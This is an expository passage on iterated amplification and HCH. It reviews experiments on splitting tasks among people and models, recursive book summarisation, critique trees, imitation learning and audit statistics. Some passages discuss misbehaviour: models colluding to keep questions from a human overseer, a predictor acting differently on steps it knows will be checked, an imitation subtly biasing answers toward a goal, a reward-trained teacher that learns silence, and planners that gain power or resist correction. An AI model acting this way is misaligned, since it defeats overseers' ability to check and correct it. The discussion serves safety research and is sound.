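Ought's judges only checked steps that someone with the whole review had laid out for them. In earlier, exploratory experiments, Ought let participants split the questions too. Over seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people used a web application called Mosaic to work mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A participant saw one node at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer its question or ask sub-questions.

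A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The short turns made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a node could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way.

The relay experiments used a chain of people instead of a tree. Each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. It is hard to say how much dividing the work contributed to the failures, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Participants did better when they spent part of their turn restating the problem for their successor or writing tests for the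 code. They sometimes inherited bugs from strangers and had little time to find them.

Slowness matters for training, because collecting human judgments from a tree of people is expensive, but it is not an objection to HCH as an ideal.

### Book summaries, with people at a few nodes

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided most of this expense by asking people about single nodes while models handled the rest of the tree. The OpenAI team, which included Christiano, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books.

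A fixed program cuts the book into passages of around 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model summarises each passage, then summarises the summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and continues upwards until one summary remains. An average book has about 200 leaves and 20 nodes directly above them, and the top is usually three levels above the leaves. Each node also receives earlier summaries from its own level as context for what has happened so far. The program does all the splitting, so this tree leaves out the step in which a person decides what to ask.

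Paid labellers wrote demonstrations, which were summaries of the text at a node. They also made comparisons, picking the better of two summaries by the model. The team began with the leaves at the start of a book, added the first node above them, and later sampled nodes from the whole tree. Above the leaves, labellers worked from model-written summaries, because paying people to write them all would have cost too much. They judged each new summary against those summaries rather than the book, so a summary could be faithful to its input and still repeat an error from a lower node, such as the death of a character who survives in the book.

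The summariser first learned to imitate the demonstrations. A second model, the reward model, learned from the comparisons to predict the log odds that a labeller would prefer one summary to another. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log odds of 1.1 mean about three to one. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This changed the node from an imitation of a group of labellers into a model trained for their predicted approval. At the largest size, the approval-trained version wrote significantly better summaries than the imitation.

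When the finished system summarised a new book, the same model handled every node and no person took part. The labellers influenced the summary only through their judgments on single nodes during training.

Those judgments were quick to collect. Labellers needed over 12 hours to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. However, the time saved is per training example, and it comes from not needing people at the other nodes. Writing a leaf summary took about 6.5 minutes including reading, so people would have needed nearly 22 hours for the 200 leaves of one book. As in Mosaic, a tree of people would have been slower than one person doing the whole job.

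### How good the summaries were

For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than people's. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention his presidency.

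The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries was better. That agreement is far from perfect, but it is high enough for the readers' judgments to be a usable standard for work that neither of them had done.

Quality fell towards the top of the tree. Summaries of full books got significantly lower ratings than summaries at any single level got when labellers compared each one with the text it summarised. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate on the way up. Labellers also agreed less with one another when the text they worked from was incoherent, so bad answers from lower levels made the human judgments less consistent as well as making the summaries worse.

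Some errors began at the leaves for lack of context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model's output described this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. A labeller who saw only the passage could easily have approved the mistake, just as Ought's judges accepted the high-school activists.

Training the upper nodes also caused a problem that Wu and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. The upper nodes learn from summaries that an earlier model wrote. As training changes the model, its leaf summaries change too, so the upper nodes receive text unlike their training data. The mismatch grows later in the book and especially higher in the tree. The team didn't measure it systematically, but they found that more training at height 0 usually improved the ratings at height 1, so they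 concentrated on the lower nodes first.

Training on the whole tree did no better than training on the first small part of it, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. The lesson for the approximation premise is that a labeller's approval of a node applies only to the inputs the labeller saw. Improving one node changes the inputs of every node above it, including nodes that people have already checked.

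### Critics of critics

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, built a tree in which people check one another's reasoning. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each. Some participants answered directly. A critic then read the question and two of these answers, and gave their own answer. A second-level critic read the question, the two answers and two critiques. Two of the tests also had a third level of critics.

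Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of criticism. On an English reading test it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%. The participants also grew more confident, and they usually took no longer. Part of the gain comes from using more people, because a third-level critique takes about as much work as seven direct answers. Third-level critiques still beat a majority vote among seven direct answers, which scored 86% in mathematics and 57% in English. The advantage over a vote among lower-level critics was smaller, and on a Chinese reading test a second-level critique tied with such a vote. One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points on these tests, so gaps of that size are weak evidence of a difference.

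These results are better than Ought's, but unlike Ought's judges, each critic saw the whole question and everything earlier participants had written. This avoids errors from missing context, but it gives up the short, isolated inputs that Christiano hoped would keep attacks away from the nodes. A misleading argument in the first answer would reach every critic above it.

Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques by AI models on harder questions. People were more accurate than the model's output from the level below in ten of twelve comparisons, but they did worse at the third level than at the second in three of the four combinations of model and test.

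### People answering the questions a model asks

Other researchers have reversed the arrangement, so that a model splits the question and people do some of the small tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each problem and propose an answer to every subtask. People had to answer the subtasks on which the model's stated confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the results.

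Xu and colleagues tried this on the problems where GPT-5-mini was least sure of its overall answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual searches, but did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. Each gain was measured on about 30 questions or fewer. The researchers suspect that, in the deception tests, the model's sub-questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. If so, the people at the leaves were never asked for the judgment that mattered.

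A larger follow-up suggests that people at the leaves can also stop acting as an independent check. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 problems. When Google's Gemini split the problems and suggested answers to the easier parts, the accuracy of a three-person committee rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the problems that Gemini got wrong when working alone, and from 89.7% to 84.9% on a set of detailed but unsafe plans for AI agents.

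One reason may be that people had little work left to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, leaving none unanswered in 86.5% of sessions. Participants could edit the answers but mostly reviewed them. Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as observational, so it doesn't prove that the help caused the lost corrections. Still, it is a reason to check what a person at a node did before counting the node as human.

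*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges who used the structured oversight procedures being tested did no better overall than judges who just consulted a capable model.

### Whose judgment counts as right

All these researchers could score the people at the nodes because someone had better information. Ought's experts had read the reviews, the final raters of the summaries had read the books, and the multiple-choice tests came with answer keys. HCH is meant for questions to which nobody already has the answer. Human judgment can still serve as a standard there, but only for the parts that are matters of judgment. The labellers' preferences helped define a good summary, but their opinions couldn't change what happened in the book, such as whether a character danced or proposed.

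*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting a hard research question will leave some subtasks on which human experts disagree, such as judging how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming. Splitting can still help if each subtask is easier to judge than the original question. A developer who trains on a pool of experts has to decide how to settle their disagreements, a decision HCH avoids by specifying one person.

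## Replacing the person with a predictor trained on that person's steps

Specifying one person also gives that person far too much work. If training needs a million answers and each takes Marta one minute, she will have to work full-time for more than eight years. Christiano and colleagues use a human predictor, H', to do most of this work in her place.

### The 2018 algorithm

The algorithm trains two models. H' learns Marta's part, which is to choose sub-questions and combine the replies. M, which the paper calls X, learns to answer questions directly. Four processes run at the same time:

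1. Marta answers a question Q with M's help. She asks a fixed number k of sub-questions, one after another, and M answers each. The system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), in which Marta wrote the sub-questions and the final answer A.
2. H' trains on these transcripts to predict what Marta wrote at each point.
3. H' answers many more questions in Marta's place, again with M's help. The system stores each question with its final answer.
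4. M trains on the stored pairs, so that it learns to give the final answer without asking anything.

For the Sunday question, Q₁ might be "Would enough people come?" and A₁ might be M's reply that about 150 would. H' learns what Marta asks after reading that reply and what she concludes at the end. M trains only on the council's question and the final answer from H'. Marta therefore influences M only through H', and M will learn any mistake that H' makes consistently.

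Christiano and colleagues expect H' to need relatively little data, because splitting a question is easier than solving it alone. Even if ten copies of M working together do only 10% better than one copy, M can still learn from their answer.

### Why H' needs continual retraining

H' has to respond to M's replies, which change as M learns. Marta ignores M's useless early answers to "Can the library afford it?" but relies on the sensible estimates it gives later. An H' trained only on the early transcripts would go on ignoring the replies, so M's progress would never improve the final answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep collecting transcripts and updating H' throughout training.

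A mistake by H' can also lead to further mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews the theory of this problem. Suppose an imitator learns only from runs in which the person made every decision, and errs on a share ε of the steps in those runs. Over T steps on its own, the bound on its errors grows as T²ε, because one wrong step can lead to situations that the person never encountered. A better training method lowers the bound to Tε if the imitator can roughly recover from its mistakes. With ten steps and an error rate of 0.1%, T²ε is 10% and Tε is 1%.

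In the 2018 algorithm, Marta makes every decision in a recorded transcript. The updates therefore keep H' up to date as M changes, but they include no examples of what Marta would do after H' asks a bad sub-question. Designers could collect some by having her take over transcripts that H' has half finished.

M's training target moves, because the answers it learns from improve as M does. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2020), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, studied robots that learn from a supervisor that is still changing. They proved that the learner's average shortfall, measured against the supervisor's eventual behaviour, shrinks towards zero. Their supervisor converges, but an amplified system might not, because it contains the learner. Christiano and colleagues stabilised their amplified system by using a running average of recent versions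 of M as the helper.

### Five puzzles and a hand-written H

The experiments used five puzzles with exact answers. M received a set of facts, such as the links in a network, and had to answer questions about them. The puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64 as M's accuracy improved.

| Task | What M had to answer | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after repeated shuffles by the same rule? | 7,000 |
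| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where an item ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks where it is after six, then where an item starting from that position would be after six more, and then looks up the effect of the last shuffle. The system supplied the correct answers to basic lookups like this last one, so these leaves contained no errors.

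M learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than the tens of millions of labelled examples the other model needed.

But H was a hand-written program that followed a short, fixed rule for each puzzle. No human took part, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn their messier ways of doing it. H also returned a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, and H' could copy this caution from thousands of uniform examples. Marta's caution is less regular, and whether an inexact imitation would keep it is a separate question.

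The results support the narrower claim that a model can learn a task from its own amplified answers without the process failing. Accuracy fell slightly at each level, since a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers at the level below. If M is right 99% of the time and a question needs two independent replies from it, both will be right about 98% of the time.

### What a small human share can do

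Hubinger also allows a designer to skip the separate H' and let M itself stand in for the person "some fixed fraction of the time". A short illustrative calculation, not taken from his paper, shows when this is equivalent to having the person there every time.

Suppose the answer is a number, such as the cost of a Sunday shift in euros. Let A be the answer that Marta gives with M's help. She supplies a share p of the training answers, and M supplies the remaining 1 − p. M learns the average of these answers, except that training always adds the same error e. When M has stopped changing,

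M = pA + (1 − p)M + e.

Subtracting (1 − p)M from both sides and dividing by p gives

M − A = e/p.

With no training error, M equals A for any p above zero. Hubinger is right in that ideal case, and Marta could lead one answer in a thousand and get the same result as leading them all. With a training error of 2 euros, M is off by 2 euros if she leads every answer, by 20 if she leads a tenth of them, and by 200 if she leads one in a hundred. A small share also slows progress, because each round closes only a fraction p of the remaining gap. At 1%, it takes 69 rounds to halve the initial gap.

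At p = 0, the equation without error is M = M, which every M satisfies. With an error e, the equation has no solution, and M drifts by e each round. A project with no person in the loop therefore needs something else to keep its answers from drifting.

The result depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that M learns an average. A model trained to return the most common answer would ignore Marta whenever her share was below half, because its own answers would outnumber hers. Predictors of a single person have the same problem. In a discussion on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, one participant imagines an important objection that a person would raise in about one round out of 100. The most likely prediction for each round omits the objection, but omitting it from all 100 could be catastrophic. A predictor that reproduced the person's probabilities would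 include it in about one round out of 100.

The calculation also assumes that the error has the same size and direction in every round. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and for small p their typical combined size is about e/√(2p), where e is now the typical error in one round. At a 1% share, the gap is then about seven times e instead of a hundred times.

A third assumption is that A stays fixed, although Marta's answer depends on M's help. Let A* be the answer she would give with flawless help, and suppose that all of M's answers are off by the same amount. If she passes on a fraction c of that error, then

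A = A* + c(M − A*), and therefore M − A* = e / (p(1 − c)).

If Marta passes on half of the error, the gap doubles. As c approaches 1, the gap grows without limit, even if she leads every answer. At c = 1 she only repeats M's answers, an empty case that HCH's own equation allows. The people in the earlier experiments who mostly reviewed answers that Gemini had already filled in may have been close to this, and it could not be detected from a log of how often a person took part.

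### Evidence from models trained on their own output

Researchers study a similar mixture in work on "model collapse", the decline of models trained on their own output. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) analyse diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. In each round, a share α of the training data is fresh and the rest comes from the current model, with no labels to tell them apart. When the errors are small, an error made m rounds ago keeps (1 − α)²ᵐ of its original effect on their measure of divergence. After ten rounds, about 12% of the effect remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth remains with 50%.

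The divergence behaves like a squared error, so this agrees with the illustration for independent errors. In the experiments, the samples from a model with 10% fresh data became increasingly scattered over 20 rounds. At 50% the damage was moderate, and at 90% the samples stayed stable.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give a more hopeful result for a simpler problem, estimating the average and spread of a normal distribution. They prove that any fixed, nonzero share of real data eventually gives the right estimates. The share can even shrink towards zero, if slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share that falls like 1/log t after t rounds is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not.

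Their system keeps all its earlier data, and its only errors come from random sampling, which averages out. A predictor that always forgets holiday pay, however, has a bias that more rounds don't remove. Even without bias, the share of real data affects how fast the estimate of the average improves. The rate is the best possible if less than half of each new batch is synthetic, but improvement becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

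*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, reports that small, fixed proportions of real data appear insufficient to stop collapse, and argues that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. The right share therefore depends on the kind of error and on how long training runs, and none of these results gives a safe percentage for a question tree. The results also assume a fixed source of real data. Marta uses M when she answers, so the theorems correspond only to the case c = 0, in which the model's mistakes never affect her.

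### Leaves, combining nodes and the root

If Marta can take only a few steps, picking them at random gives her mostly leaves. In a deep tree with ten sub-questions per node, 90% of the nodes are leaves. Of 300 random steps from such a tree, about 270 would be leaves, 27 would be one level up, and three would be higher. The top node would almost never appear.

The person is least necessary at many of the leaves, because records can answer those questions, just as the system supplied basic facts in the 2018 experiments. The leaf question about the unwilling colleague is an exception, so designers should consider a question's content as well as its position in the tree. But errors at the leaves spread upwards, and in the book-summary experiments more training at the leaves usually improved the level above.

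Putting Marta at the root requires only one step from her per tree and leaves the final decision to her. She can reject an absurd reply, but she probably won't notice a visitor count that is wrong by a third.

For training, there is a strong case for spending her time on the combining nodes, because H' has to learn these steps. In the 2018 algorithm, M answers sub-questions directly and any question can be the top of a small tree, so designers can cover every level with little effort. The training questions must then include the sub-questions that arise at lower levels. Christiano and colleagues had suitable sets of questions from the start, but they say that in realistic settings the designer would have to construct one.

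The formula e/p is a rough guide to dividing Marta's time. Suppose M's error per round is 1 euro on heating questions and 9 euros on wage questions. If Marta leads 10% of each, the gaps are 10 and 90 euros, or 100 in total. If she leads 5% of the heating questions and 15% of the wage questions, the gaps are 20 and 60 euros, or 80 in total. This is the lowest total for the same effort, because the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the errors. If she gave all her time to wages, nothing would keep the heating answers close to hers. But a designer rarely knows the errors in advance.

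### Sending uncertain steps to a person

When we don't know which of a model's answers are wrong, we can use its confidence as a substitute. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, which raters had to mark as accurate or not. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid runs agreed. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

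Giving people just those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. But as raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

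The fact-checker was right about as often as its confidence suggested, and people remained comparatively accurate where it struggled. Xu and colleagues found much less benefit across a wider range of tasks. Combining human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to at most 69.3%, a gain too small for their study to establish reliably. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, and confidence didn't identify those items well. On tests of detecting deception, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

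Their version with question trees had the same weakness. GPT-5-mini split the average problem into almost nine subtasks and sent 20% of them to people. On questions about long texts, where accuracy rose most, it sent only 0.5%. Human answers to flagged subtasks can therefore explain little of that gain, and more of it may have come from splitting the problems or from optional corrections. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by 41.7 points. The study used one model and lay participants, and experts might have added more.

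A second model can look for errors in answers that the first model, M, is confident about. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* trains an adversary to predict how good M's answers are. When a person splits a question in two, M answers the part the adversary predicts M will answer better, and the person takes another step on the other part. One reader suggested a simpler rule that could send neither part, one part or both to the person, depending on the adversary's scores.

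An accurate adversary would also make the tree easier to inspect, because a reviewer could follow the most suspicious branch without opening all the others. The proposal lists several ways the scheme could fail. One model may become much stronger than the other. The two models may have their own goals and cooperate to keep a particular question away from the person, which would make p practically zero for that question. M may also misbehave only on inputs that the adversary cannot find.

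### Asking when several predictors disagree

Cohen and colleagues use disagreement between models of a person to decide how often to ask that person. Their imitator keeps the models that best fit the person's past choices. It chooses each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability.

Suppose three plausible models of Marta give a 90%, 80% and 30% chance that she would ask for volunteers, and a 10%, 20% and 70% chance that she would require someone to work. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it asks for volunteers with probability 30%, requires someone to work with probability 10%, and consults Marta with the remaining 60%. If all three models gave the same probabilities, it would not consult her.

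Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator consults the person at a rate that falls towards zero, and that events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. In a toy simulation, the person was a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator consulted her about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Clients made requests at only three steps in eight, so she handled about 4% of the requests.

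The guarantee holds only if the candidates include a correct model of the person from the start. The simulation had about half a million candidates, one of which was exactly right, but nobody has such a list for Marta. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* also relies on disagreement and assumes that one of the predictors is good.

The guarantee can require many human answers when trees are large. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online discussion of the work, one commenter considers keeping the probability of a catastrophe within 1 + ε times what it would be with the person in charge. The number of questions to the person must then grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, and HCH might require ε to be as small as 1/N. If N is the number of nodes, the reason is that the factor compounds across them, so a factor of 1.01 at each of 1,000 nodes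 becomes about 21,000. With ε at 1/N, a billion-node tree would need on the order of a billion human answers, although the same answers could serve many trees.

Another participant sketched a method that needs fewer resources, for people whose answers involve no randomness. The amount it needs depends on how plausible the harmful models are compared with the correct one. The two participants disagreed about whether that ratio would be manageable.

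### What a clean audit can establish

Suppose Marta checks 300 randomly chosen steps taken by H' and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 1%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, a million steps would still contain about 10,000 faults, and about one in eight of Marta's thirteen-node trees would contain at least one, if faults occur independently. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million checks with no faults.

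This assumes that Marta recognises every fault she sees. If she notices only half of them, the same clean audit limits the rate to about 2%.

The limit also applies only to steps like those in the sample. If questions about forcing someone to work make up one step in a thousand, the 300 checks have a 74% chance of including none. According to *Active learning for opaque predictors*, the more fundamental problem with occasional human feedback is that a predictor can keep making bad predictions in situations that rarely or never get checked. In its example, a predictor gives equal weight to a correct model and to an adversarial one that differs only in a few strategically chosen situations. A single human answer in one of those situations would expose the adversarial model, but random checks may take a very long time to reach one. Designers can check rare and serious types of question separately,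 which helps if they know what to look for.

The predictor must also be unable to distinguish the steps a person will check from the rest. Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* depends on this, since its predictor has to forecast what the overseer would say before a random draw reveals whether she will be consulted. If H' could detect which steps will be checked, those steps might differ from the rest.

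A predictor with a perfect record on single steps can still produce steps that are inconsistent with each other. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives an abstract example that can be adapted to the library. Suppose Marta would compensate Sunday staff with either extra pay or a day off, but never both, and H' cannot predict which she prefers. The two options come up at separate nodes. H' independently says yes to each with 50% probability, which is the best prediction it can make. The staff then get both in a quarter of the trees and neither in another quarter.

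Auditing one node at a time would not find an error here. Marta would have to answer both questions in the same audit to expose the problem, and such joint audits take more work as more nodes depend on one another. According to the discussion of this example, predicting large computations made of human answers seems intractable, but a tree of slightly different Martas could still be useful. Majority votes could reduce some of the tree's local errors. Christiano was similarly optimistic about a tree of predicted people and pessimistic about predicting HCH itself with all the connections between its nodes intact.

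## Whether an inexact imitation keeps a person's good intentions

A tree of slightly inexact copies of Marta is useful only if the copies keep her good intentions and her caution. An exact copy would write what she would write in every situation, so the trust premise would hold for it to the extent that it holds for her. Real training produces inexact copies. The approximation premise allows them to be worse than Marta at the work, as long as they don't pursue different goals.

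Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2018, in a critique of Christiano's programme. He granted that an exact imitation of a human is exactly as aligned as that human, and this was what interested him in the proposal. In his example, anyone can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trusted programmer would write only what the programmer would have written, so nobody would need to look for hidden functions.

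How quickly this protection fades depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky considered an imitation that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He thought developers would have a fairly good guarantee if they knew for certain that this was the only difference. But if they knew only that people couldn't tell the imitation from a human, he thought they would have none against anything people can't detect.

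He also thought that close imitation is harder than it sounds. Building a Go program that could beat the Japanese master Shusaku is easier than building one that imitates him well enough to fool a scholar. It seemed to Yudkowsky "a pretty huge ask" for an imitation to stay intelligent and good even as one clerk in a vast bureaucracy where nobody understands the whole. He expected that any system able to do this would already be powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers would need some other way of making it safe first.

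Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He expected imperfect imitations to make mistakes everywhere, and he wanted to train them so that a large loss of ability would not come with a loss of alignment. He relied on a more capable overseer to inspect the imitation's reasoning, and on methods for finding the situations in which it would behave worst. He said both were hard problems.

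Some years later, after OpenAI released GPT-3, Christiano argued that progress in language models had made Yudkowsky's view look much less plausible. He thought inexact imitations would probably do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one ought to do, well before they were powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end. He was less sure that they would keep these properties when many worked together, though he thought it likely. He didn't regard the question as settled.

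Others in the discussion weren't persuaded. One said that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence about a stronger successor. Another pointed out that people say lying is wrong and also lie, and that a good imitation of human text would do both. Christiano's reply is better evidence about stated values than about conduct. Current commercial assistants don't settle the question either, because their developers don't train them to imitate a particular person.

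### The robot that learns to fail

A developer who wants only imitation still has to decide what counts as a close imitation. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By several natural measures of closeness, the robot imitates the person best if it fails every time.

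One of those measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares two probability distributions. If x runs over the possible outcomes, then

KL(robot‖human) = Σ robot(x) ln [robot(x) / human(x)].

A robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit but with natural logarithms). The developer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does this, so human(x) is zero for slow success, and a robot that did it even once in a thousand tries would have an infinite divergence.

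A question tree could have the same problem. Suppose Marta answers most questions about the building from memory and writes "I don't know" to the rest. A model without her memories could find many of the answers by searching the records and citing them, but she never writes answers like that. If the model must avoid writing anything she wouldn't, its best option is to say "I don't know" every time, which is harmless at one node but makes the whole tree useless.

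Christiano concludes that developers have no guarantee that an imitator "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and shouldn't want one. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes a partial repair: the person does the task in a way that the machine can copy. A second AI system tries to tell their work apart. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to pass for the machine while always completing the task. The person in the example would learn to stack blocks slowly, and Marta would look things up and cite them.

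The machine then learns only what it and the person can do in the same way. For example, if one can move only by walking and the other only by crawling, neither can teach the other to move. This is attractive for safety because nothing in the game rewards effects on the outside world, so any planning about how to do the task comes from the person.

### What ordinary training penalises

Developers usually train an imitator to give high probability to what the person did. This minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(human‖robot), which averages over the person's behaviour instead of the robot's.

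The change matters a great deal in the block example. If the robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, this divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, so it gives no reason to prefer failure to slow success. If the robot instead manages a quick stack 1% of the time, the divergence is about 4.18 nats when it fails the other 99%, and about 4.33 nats when it fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly the other 94%. Failure still scores better, but only by 0.15 nats, so a small extra reward for finished stacks would reverse the order.

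Ordinary training therefore gives a much smaller penalty to acts that the person would never perform. If an imitation of Marta is perfect except that 1% of the time it writes something she never would, KL(human‖imitation) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while KL(imitation‖human) is infinite. The smaller penalty keeps the robot from learning to fail, but it also allows conduct that the developer chose imitation to prevent.

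Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that better data won't remove this tolerance. They study an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the person's conduct and favours short ones. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, then predicts actions that maximise some reward. Both fit the records equally well, so if describing the switch takes ten extra bits, the imitator gives the second explanation about a thousandth of the weight of the first, however many ordinary days it has observed. With more data, unprecedented events take more bits to describe, which reduces the second explanation's weight, but extremely slowly.

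A thousandth of the weight may not matter much while the imitator only answers questions, but it matters more if later training searches for answers that earn a high reward. In the researchers' experiment, the language model Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher with rewards for cheerful replies from the student, while limiting how far it could diverge from the original model over a whole conversation.

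The teacher learned to say nothing. Silence from the student counted as neutral, which reliably earned half the maximum reward. The limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model would show in roughly one conversation in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. A language model judge preferred the original teacher in 85% of comparisons.

Nobody in the experiment was harmed, and both models were far weaker than the ideal in the theory. The result still applies to trees, because a tree can contain a search of this kind. If Marta asks an imitation for a thousand answers and keeps the most persuasive, an answer it gives once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of being among the thousand. Training the imitation further for approval would have a similar effect.

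Their proposed remedy builds on Cohen and colleagues' earlier cautious imitator, which may ask the person when its models of that person disagree. If one of those models is correct, the imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the person would, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. But nobody knows how to approximate the method well at the scale of a language model, and the imitator might stop to ask for help at an inconvenient moment.

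### How faults add up

An imitation that is reliable enough to answer one question may be too unreliable to use throughout a tree. If faults are independent and each node has a 1% chance of one, about 12% of Marta's thirteen-node trees contain a fault, as do 63% of hundred-node trees. To keep the chance of a fault in a tree of 1.1 billion nodes to at most 5%, the rate per node would have to be no higher than about one in 20 billion.

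Not every fault reaches the top, however. A combining node may notice that an answer is absurd and ignore it. Suppose each combining node catches half of the faulty answers that reach it. A fault at one of the nine leaves then has a one-in-four chance of affecting the final answer, because it must pass two nodes, and a fault at one of the three nodes above them has a one-in-two chance. The expected number of faults that affect the answer is

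1% + 3 × ½ × 1% + 9 × ¼ × 1% = 4.75%.

In a deeper tree, each new level has three times as many nodes, and each fault there has half the chance of getting through, so the level adds 1.5 times as many expected faults as the one above. After ten levels the expected total is more than one. If each node caught three quarters of the faults, each level would add fewer than the one above, and the expected total would stay below 0.04 at any depth. To keep the total bounded as the tree deepens, a node with b sub-questions must let through less than one fault in b, which means catching more than two thirds of them with three sub-questions and more than 90% with ten.

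This is encouraging for a tree whose faults are ordinary mistakes. A visitor count of 24,000 looks wrong, and a second node can check it. The calculation no longer holds if the nodes share their faults or if a fault is hard to notice.

That second possibility separates a slip from a harmful aim. If an imitation writes 160 visitors where Marta would have written 180, the error has no purpose, and errors elsewhere may offset it. An imitation that aimed to get the library opened could overstate attendance and understate wages, always by too little for anyone to question. Each answer would be closer to Marta's than the slip was, so a measure of distance from her answers would rate this imitation as the better one.

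### Planning without the person's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them should learn something like a planning process. It probably won't learn exactly the right one, and could become a capable planner with the wrong goals. Many goals give a planner reason to gain power or resist correction.

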